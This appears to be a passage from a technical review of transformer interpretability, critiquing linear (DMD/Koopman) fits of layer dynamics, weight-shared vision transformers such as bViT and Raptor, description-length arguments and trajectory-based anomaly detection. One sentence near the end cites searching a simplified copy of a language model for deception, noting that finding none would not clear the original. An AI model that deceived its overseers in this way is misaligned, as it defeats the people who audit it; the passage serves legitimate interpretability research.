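The halving rule is linear in the angle but not in the coordinates of the vector. Koopman operator theory builds on this idea by describing a nonlinear system through functions of its state, called observables, that evolve linearly. In this example the angle is the right observable, and its eigenvalue of 0.5 is the true rate of contraction. Ordinary DMD uses only the coordinates as observables. For a neural network, nobody knows the right observables in advance, so *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* (Aswani and Jabari, 2026) trains a network to find them.

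### What the DINOv2 fit can support

A single trajectory through DINOv2-Giant has 41 states of 1,536 dimensions each, which form 40 pairs of neighbouring states. If the 40 input states are linearly independent, some matrix reproduces every step exactly, whatever the network did. Keeping only ten directions rules out most exact fits, but we can still learn little from the eigenvalues without a measure of how well the matrix predicts the next state, which Jacobs and colleagues do not report.

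Giving every state unit length also restricts the eigenvalues. A mode that grew by 5% per layer would be seven times as large after 40 layers, and if every mode shrank quickly, the predicted state would shrink towards zero. A good fit therefore needs at least one eigenvalue near the unit circle. Jacobs and colleagues themselves say that the eigenvalues lie inside the circle because of the normalisation.

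Even the equal-step random walk used earlier as a null model for phases has an eigenvalue near the unit circle. For its normalised states after layers 1 to 40, DMD without truncation gives one eigenvalue of $\sqrt{39/40} \approx 0.987$ and zeros for the rest. With truncation to ten directions, more eigenvalues should lie near the circle, because the strongest components of a random walk change slowly from one step to the next. Running the rank-10 fit on simulated walks would show how much of the DINOv2 result a random walk does not explain.

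Averaging the tokens hides how they interact. If two patches move from ±30 to ±15 degrees, their mean direction stays at 0 and DMD gives an eigenvalue of 1, even though the angle between them has halved. The strongly contracting patch eigenvalues therefore describe how the average patch changes over depth and do not show that patches move closer together.

Averaging also makes the token types hard to compare. The CLS state is a single token, the register state is the mean of four tokens, and the patch state is the mean of 256. Averaging removes variation, so it alone could explain why the singular values fall off slowest for CLS and fastest for patches. Fitting DMD to one patch at a time would test this.

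Jacobs and colleagues fit one map to all 40 layers, although they argue that each phase has its own rule. Suppose a quantity shrinks by a factor of 0.9 for three layers and then 0.5 for three more. The best single factor is 0.81, which describes neither phase. The same problem may affect the fit for the CLS token, which has eigenvalues near 1 even though the token turns sharply near the end. Most of the 40 steps come before that turn and can dominate the fit.

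### A better linear test of the phases

These problems largely disappear if one fits a separate map to each phase, uses many images and measures the error on new ones. Even the last phase of DINOv2 ViT-B, which has only two layers, gives 20,000 pairs of states from 10,000 images, far more than the 768 dimensions of each state. The map should include a constant offset so that it can have a nonzero fixed point without an eigenvalue of 1.

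The next step is to compare the prediction error of one linear map per phase with the errors from copying the input unchanged, fitting a separate linear map to each layer, and fitting one map to the whole network. If the phases are real and roughly linear, one map per phase should predict almost as well as one per layer and clearly better than one for the whole network. Each phase's map should also stay accurate when applied repeatedly to its own outputs throughout the phase. Failing these tests would not refute the block-recurrent hypothesis, which allows nonlinear blocks.

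Adding the average patch as an input would test the mean-field comparison directly:

$$x^{(i)}_{\ell+1} \approx A\,x^{(i)}_\ell + B\,\bar x_\ell + c.$$

Here $\bar x_\ell$ is the mean patch token of the same image. If patches respond to their image's average, this model should predict layer updates on new images better than one without $B$. Replacing $\bar x_\ell$ with the average from a different image should remove that advantage. If the patches only follow a fixed pull, the matrix $A$ and the offset $c$ should be enough.

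### Koopman subspaces in language models

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, take several of these precautions in a study of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They use 100 prompts from each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and fit one linear map of rank 100 per subject to the layer-to-layer steps of all its prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, each fit uses 3,600 pairs of 2,048-dimensional states.

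Given the true state at one layer, the map predicts the next layer's state with an average relative error of 18.4%. The share of variance it explains changes greatly with depth.

| Step in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Word embeddings to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Between layers 3 and 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

Kayal and Dashti conclude that the middle of the network is nearly linear. However, on five subjects, the fitted DMD map had an error of 19.0%, compared with 24.5% for copying the input, so it removes only about a fifth of the error that copying leaves. They do not break this comparison down by layer, so it is unclear how much of the 0.99 comes from copying. They also do not describe separate test prompts for measuring the error.

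Even at its best, a nonlinear version of DMD had an error of 64%, much higher than the error from copying the input. This shows that the nonlinear method failed, and it is only weak evidence that the layers themselves are linear.

Kayal and Dashti use the maps mainly to compare subjects. They take the subspace spanned by a subject's 50 strongest modes as its "fingerprint" and measure the angles between subspaces. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subject's nearest neighbour belongs to the same broad category 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. To check that the fingerprints are stable, they split each subject's prompts in half and fitted each half separately. For 97% of subjects, the fingerprint from one half was closest to that subject's fingerprint from the other, compared with 2% by chance. Across all seven models, this figure ranged from 93% to 100%. Jacobs and colleagues report no comparable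 check for the DINOv2 eigenvalues.

A stable fingerprint may still reflect which states a subject visits rather than how the network transforms them, since every DMD mode is a combination of the states in $X_2$. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare their fingerprints with simpler ones, such as a subject's average state. Shuffling the columns of $X_2$, so that states are no longer paired with their true successors, would be another control. If the shuffled fingerprints identify subjects equally well, the dynamics do not improve identification.

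Testing a linear model on interventions can provide stronger evidence than fitting it to states. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that a linear model with only 32 dimensions closely reproduces how GPT-2-large's final output shifts when one adds a vector at each layer. With the linear model kept at this size, the agreement improves in larger GPT-2 models. The linear model is accurate only within a given context, not across all inputs. The equivalent test for DINOv2 would disturb the tokens at each layer of a phase and check whether the phase's linear map predicts the resulting change at the end of the phase.

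## Using shared computation to explain what the network does

If a vision transformer reuses a few operations, we might be able to explain it by studying three blocks instead of twelve layers, though nobody seems to have shown yet that this saves work on a pretrained network. The clearest gains so far come from networks that share weights by design, where an analyst can follow one attention head or neuron from the first step to the last. An ordinary vision transformer doesn't allow this, because neuron 100 in layer 3 and neuron 100 in layer 9 have separate weights and need not correspond.

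### Following the same head and neuron

Byra and colleagues measured where each attention head attends in the Base-size bViT, whose single block runs twelve times and which is nearly as accurate as their ordinary ViT-B. They used 12,419 ImageNet validation images in which the labelled object has an outline. They counted a hit for a head when the point that the CLS token attends to most lay inside the outline. The best head's hit rate peaks around the middle steps, before classification accuracy does. Other heads peak at different steps.

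The attention maps alone do not establish that the block first locates the object and then identifies it, because a head can attend to the object without later steps using its output. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped transformers, treats attention patterns only as descriptive evidence and pairs them with interventions. For bViT, one test would be to switch off the best head only at steps 6 and 7 and check whether the final classification gets worse.

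The evidence from individual neurons is more limited. Byra and colleagues show the shift described earlier, from simple textures to more structured patterns, in three neurons. These examples prove that a fixed neuron can change its preference, but three neurons are too few to estimate how many do.

### Which weights matter at which step

For a more systematic comparison, Byra and colleagues split each weight matrix $W$ into its singular directions:

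$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term measures how much of the pattern $v_i$ the input contains, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and adds that much of the pattern $u_i$ to the output. These directions are the same at all twelve steps. To find out when each one matters, they imagine a dial $a_{t,i}$ on direction $i$ at step $t$, normally set to 1. If $G_t$ is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the use of $W$ at step $t$, then turning the dial changes the loss at the rate $\sigma_i u_i^\top G_t v_i$. The importance of the direction is the average size of this rate over the training images:

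$$I_{t,i} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\sigma_i u_i^\top G_t v_i|\,\big].$$

The absolute value matters because a direction can help on some images and hurt on others. If $\sigma_i = 2$ and $u_i^\top G_t v_i$ is 0.3 on half the images and −0.3 on the rest, the average without the absolute value is zero, but the importance is 0.6.

The rankings mentioned earlier come from splitting the gradient into a CLS part and a patch part and ranking the directions separately for each part at every step. The patch ranking is fairly stable, but the CLS ranking in the first feed-forward matrix reorganises around steps 8 and 9. The two rankings become more alike towards the end.

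Some of the stability comes from the formula. The factor $\sigma_i$ is the same at every step, so directions with large singular values tend to rank high throughout, regardless of the gradients. This applies to both CLS and patches, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The number of tokens might explain it, because the patch ranking combines 196 tokens with varied content and could look stable even if the rankings for individual patches do not.

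The rankings are only first-order estimates, so Byra and colleagues tested them by deleting directions without retraining. When they kept the most important 40% of the directions in the value matrix, chosen separately for each step, accuracy fell from 78% to about 54%. With one selection for all steps, it fell to about 23%. This comparison favors separate selections, because they can use more distinct directions over the whole computation. A better control keeps the same twelve selections but assigns them to the wrong steps. This also lowered accuracy, so it matters which directions are kept at which step. Pruning the query matrix did less damage, and the methods differed less.

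Many directions are nonetheless important at most steps. If each of the twelve steps kept a random 40% of the directions, only about 1.5% of those kept at least once would be kept at nine or more steps. Byra and colleagues found far more directions kept at nine or more steps than chance predicts, and fewer kept at five to eight. They describe a persistent backbone whose contribution changes with the stage of the computation, although the constant factor $\sigma_i$ probably accounts for part of the persistence.

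The changing roles may help bViT adapt to new datasets with few trainable parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adjusts a frozen network by adding a small trainable correction to its weight matrices. In bViT, one correction to the query and value matrices serves all twelve steps and needs 25,000 parameters, while the corrections for an ordinary ViT-B need 296,000. Average accuracy on eight new datasets is 86.7% for bViT and 87.1% for ViT-B. Byra and colleagues suggest that a shared correction works this well because it has different effects at different stages, but they did not test that explanation.

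### Fewer weights, but not fewer functions

A shared block therefore reduces the number of weights to study more than it reduces the number of functions to explain. The earlier example of a block that adds 1 to small numbers and doubles larger ones has a short formula, but an explanation still has to cover both cases and when each applies. In reViT, part of the change in what the block does is explicit, because the router of Bulat and colleagues mixes different feed-forward weights at each depth, whereas in bViT only the state can select what the block does.

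In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) show such selection in a small looped transformer. They trained a two-layer block, repeated six times, to find the node eight steps along a path in a graph. They then froze the block and trained linear maps, each of which adjusts the state before one extra pass. One map made the block advance one node in 99.6% of tests on new graphs, and another made it advance two nodes in 98.2%. The maps act on each token separately and cannot look up the next node, so the frozen block must perform both moves.

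Wu and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention. When they copied only the attention patterns from a steered run into an unsteered one, one-node accuracy rose from 39.2% to 61.6%. Copying the unsteered patterns into a steered run lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. To explain this block, we would need to know which features of the state change the attention pattern, and a list of the block's components doesn't provide that.

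How much components change roles varies between models. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined eight language models and found that attention heads keep their roles from one pass to the next. One likely reason is that their loops contain 4 to 48 layers, so different heads can specialise in different stages within a single pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studies these layers separately and, according to Olszowiec and colleagues' summary, found that the loop goes through the usual stages of a feed-forward model on every pass. bViT has only one layer, which must perform every stage. Raptor's blocks also have one layer each, but cover a shorter stretch of the computation, so their components may change roles less than bViT's.

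### A short program for the network

Jacobs and colleagues offer a more abstract reason to expect simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, however long the program takes to run. Levin complexity also charges for running time. For a program $p$ of length $|p|$ that runs for $T(p)$ steps, the cost is

$$|p| + \log T(p),$$

and the Levin complexity is the lowest cost of any program that computes the function.

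Suppose that $k$ shared blocks reproduce a network exactly, with tolerance $\varepsilon = 0$. One can then write a program that contains the blocks' weights and the number of times each block runs. It computes the same function as the network in about the same time, so with $R(f)$ for the network's running time,

$$K_{\mathrm{Levin}}(f) \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{DL}(B_j) + O(k \log L) + \log R(f) + O(1),$$

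where $\mathrm{DL}(B_j)$ is the number of bits needed to store block $j$. The table estimates the terms for a ViT-B at 16 bits per weight, leaving out the patch encoder.

| Part of the cost | Twelve separate layers | Three shared blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,360 million bits | 340 million bits |
| Schedule | none | fewer than 20 bits |
| Logarithm of running time | about 34 bits | about 34 bits |

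Almost all the saving is in the weights. Jacobs and colleagues prefer Levin's measure because shared blocks keep the running time unchanged, but running time barely affects the measure. A program that took a million times as long would add only 20 bits. The block-recurrent hypothesis requires equal computation, which is a far stricter condition than any in the Levin bound.

The bound also does not apply to DINOv2 as it stands, because the proof requires a program whose output matches the network's bit for bit, and Raptor does not reproduce DINOv2 exactly. Making Raptor's program match DINOv2 would require adding a correction for every possible image, and the full correction might not be shorter than DINOv2's own weights. Depth scaling is a smaller problem, since a table of its scales would add only about 0.1% to the length of the three blocks.

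One could instead look for the shortest program that matches the network to within a stated average error. Raptor gives an upper bound on the length of that program, at whatever error it achieves. But shared blocks have an advantage only if the program must also reproduce the network's intermediate states. If the error covers only the final state, three ordinary layers that run once, as in the student networks of Tomar and colleagues, take as many bits as three shared blocks and run faster. A low average error on natural images is also little evidence of how well the program does on an unusual one.

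Even a short, exact program can be hard to understand. The cellular automaton Rule 110 updates a row of cells using a table of only eight bits. Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation, so there is no general shortcut for predicting what it will do. A telephone directory takes many bits to store but is easy to understand. Three blocks with 21 million unexplained weights are a shorter description than twelve blocks with 85 million, but a person can't understand either network by reading its weights.

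### One block per phase, and dictionaries at the boundaries

Jacobs and colleagues suggest that reused operations may offer a tractable way to understand the network's mechanism. They have not yet used Raptor for this, and they measured trajectories in the original DINOv2-Giant. Repeating the bViT analysis on Raptor's blocks would be feasible, but no one seems to have published such a study. Depth scaling would complicate the analysis, because a neuron's role could change with either the state or the scales. Running a step on its usual state but with another step's scales would separate these two effects.

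Another proposal is to train feature dictionaries only at the end of each phase. A feature dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder, describes each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and the hope is that each direction stands for something recognisable. Covering every layer of a ViT-B takes twelve dictionaries, but three might be enough if states within a phase are alike. The same applies to linear probes. Jacobs and colleagues do not test this, and no one else appears to have published a test.

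High similarity does not guarantee that one dictionary would work for several layers. Two states of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 still differ by 32% of that length, and the features of interest may lie in the part that differs. A direct test would train a dictionary on the states after layer 6 of DINOv2 ViT-B and apply it, unchanged, to those after layers 5 and 7. It should work about equally well on both. A dictionary trained on the states after layer 7 should do clearly worse on those after layer 8, which lie across the block boundary, than on those after layer 6.

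One study of vision models suggests that looking only at phase boundaries could miss useful information. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, trained linear probes on the updates of individual layers and combined them with a probe on the final state. Accuracy improved in 71 of 72 combinations of model and dataset, by 4.4 points on average. For a DeiT III model on a dataset of car types, it rose from 59.1% to 75.1%. Intermediate layers evidently hold fine detail that is hard to read out from the final state. De la Jara and colleagues did not test whether the layers at phase boundaries would have been enough, though their method could easily do so.

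### Detecting unusual images

De la Jara and colleagues also made the most developed attempt to detect unusual inputs from their trajectories. They average the states of each class at every layer to obtain a typical route, and subtract this route from an image's own states. A small network, trained on ordinary images only, then predicts each remainder from the one before:

$$\hat r_{\ell+1} = g(r_\ell + e_\ell),$$

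where $e_\ell$ is a learned vector for the layer. Large prediction errors, added up over depth, mark an image as unusual. The method combines this score with a standard one computed from the final state.

The usual measure is the share of unusual images that a detector wrongly accepts when it is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. Adding the trajectory to one strong final-state detector lowered this share in 131 of 152 comparisons, by 4.3 points on average. The share fell from 24.8% to 19.2% for images far from the training classes, but only from 42.9% to 40.8% for close ones. The close images often matter more, since an unfamiliar animal that resembles a familiar one is harder to detect than a page of digits.

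This demonstrates a use of trajectories but not of recurrence, because the method ignores phases and also works on convolutional networks. De la Jara and colleagues found that predicting backwards through the layers was easier than predicting forwards, and that putting the layers in a different fixed order did little harm. They therefore interpret the result as continuity between layers, not as a process running in time. Their predictor $g$ already resembles a shared block with a step number. Comparing it with a version that has one predictor per phase and no layer vector would show whether the phases add anything.

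### What language-model studies have gained

Work on language models has so far been mostly descriptive. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate of Llama's state against its rate of change with depth, and counted about eleven loops per coordinate over 64 half-layers, compared with almost none after shuffling the layers. They liken the loops to unstable periodic orbits, but any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls will trace loops in such a plot, because the point moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. Fernando and Guitchounts hope the findings will help people build more reliable systems, but they don't test any such application.

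Kayal and Dashti's topic fingerprints come closer to an explanation. Machine learning is among the nearest neighbours of both econometrics and computer security, a link the subjects' names do not suggest. Kayal and Dashti think the model may apply the same quantitative reasoning to all three. They did not intervene on the directions involved, so the fingerprints do not show that the model uses those directions.

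In models with an explicit loop, every pass ends at the same place in the network, so Olszowiec and colleagues could use the model's own output layer to read a prediction after each pass. In six of the eight models, 76 to 89% of the generated tokens were already final after the first pass. The Ouro models have a built-in stopping rule, which triggered more than three passes after the answer had stopped changing. Stopping these models earlier could save computation.

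### Does an explanation of the copy hold for the original?

If an analyst finds a direction in Raptor's first block that separates objects from backgrounds, DINOv2 may still have no such direction, because of the proxy-fidelity problem mentioned earlier. Likewise, failing to find a feature in Raptor doesn't show that DINOv2 lacks it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of searching for deception in a simplified copy of a language model, where finding none would not show that the original is free of it.

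The risk is real because the way a network is trained affects which operations it learns, even when the task stays the same. In five matched pairs of graph models, Wu and colleagues found that supervising the intermediate steps during training changed which moves the models could later select. Raptor is trained with supervision at every layer, whereas DINOv2 ViT-B was trained to match only the final features of a larger model.

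Simplifying a network can also hide what it can do. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* simplified language models by, for example, keeping only the leading singular directions of their keys and queries, and the simplified versions often made the originals appear to generalise less well than they did. Pruning bViT is a similar edit, so conclusions drawn from the pruned versions need checking against the full bViT.

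An easy first check is to compare errors image by image. DINOv2 ViT-B misclassifies 15.5% of ImageNet images and the three-block Raptor misclassifies 17.0%. The two models could have these error rates whether they misclassify mostly the same images or mostly different ones.

| Relation between the errors | Only DINOv2 right (%) | Only Raptor right (%) | Exactly one right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor repeats every DINOv2 error | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
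| Errors are independent | about 14 | about 13 | about 27 |
| No errors in common | 17.0 | 15.5 | 32.5 |

If Raptor computes much the same thing as its teacher, the true figure should be near the low end. Any network makes errors on hard images, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as the disagreement between DINOv2 ViT-B and ViT-S. When Raptor and its teacher are both wrong, it also helps to check whether they choose the same wrong class. If Raptor disagrees with its teacher mostly on images with several objects, for example, the analyst knows not to trust explanations based on Raptor for those images.

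Agreement on outputs still leaves the mechanism open, so the stronger check transfers an intervention. The analyst uses the explanation to choose a change $\delta$ to the state, such as removing the object direction after layer 5, and makes it in both networks. Let $\Delta$ be the resulting change in the original's final state, before the last normalisation, and $\hat\Delta$ the change in the copy's. A simple score is

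$$q = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat\Delta - \Delta\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\delta - \Delta\|^2}.$$

The score uses this denominator because residual connections carry $\delta$ to the end of both networks even if no later layer responds to it. A copy scores 0 if it only passes the change along, and 1 if it matches the original's final change exactly. If a change of length 1 grows to 3 in the original and 2.5 in the copy, all in the same direction, the score is $1 - 0.25/4 \approx 0.94$. If it grows to only 1.5 in the copy, the score drops to 0.44.

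Random changes of the same size show whether the copy responds correctly to disturbances in general. If the copy scored high on those but low on the object direction, it would be a good approximation overall but wrong about what it was supposed to explain. The analyst should also compute the score on images not used to find the direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests training surrogates to match the original under interventions as well. If Raptor's training included such interventions, the test would need kinds that the training had left out.

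This method works for claims about states, because Raptor learns to reproduce DINOv2's states in the same coordinates. Claims about individual heads or neurons do not transfer as easily, because nothing in Raptor's loss makes its third attention head correspond to any head in DINOv2. The analyst first has to restate such a claim in terms of states, for example that by layer 7 the CLS token contains information from the object's patches. Replacing those patches in DINOv2 before layer 7 would then test the claim.
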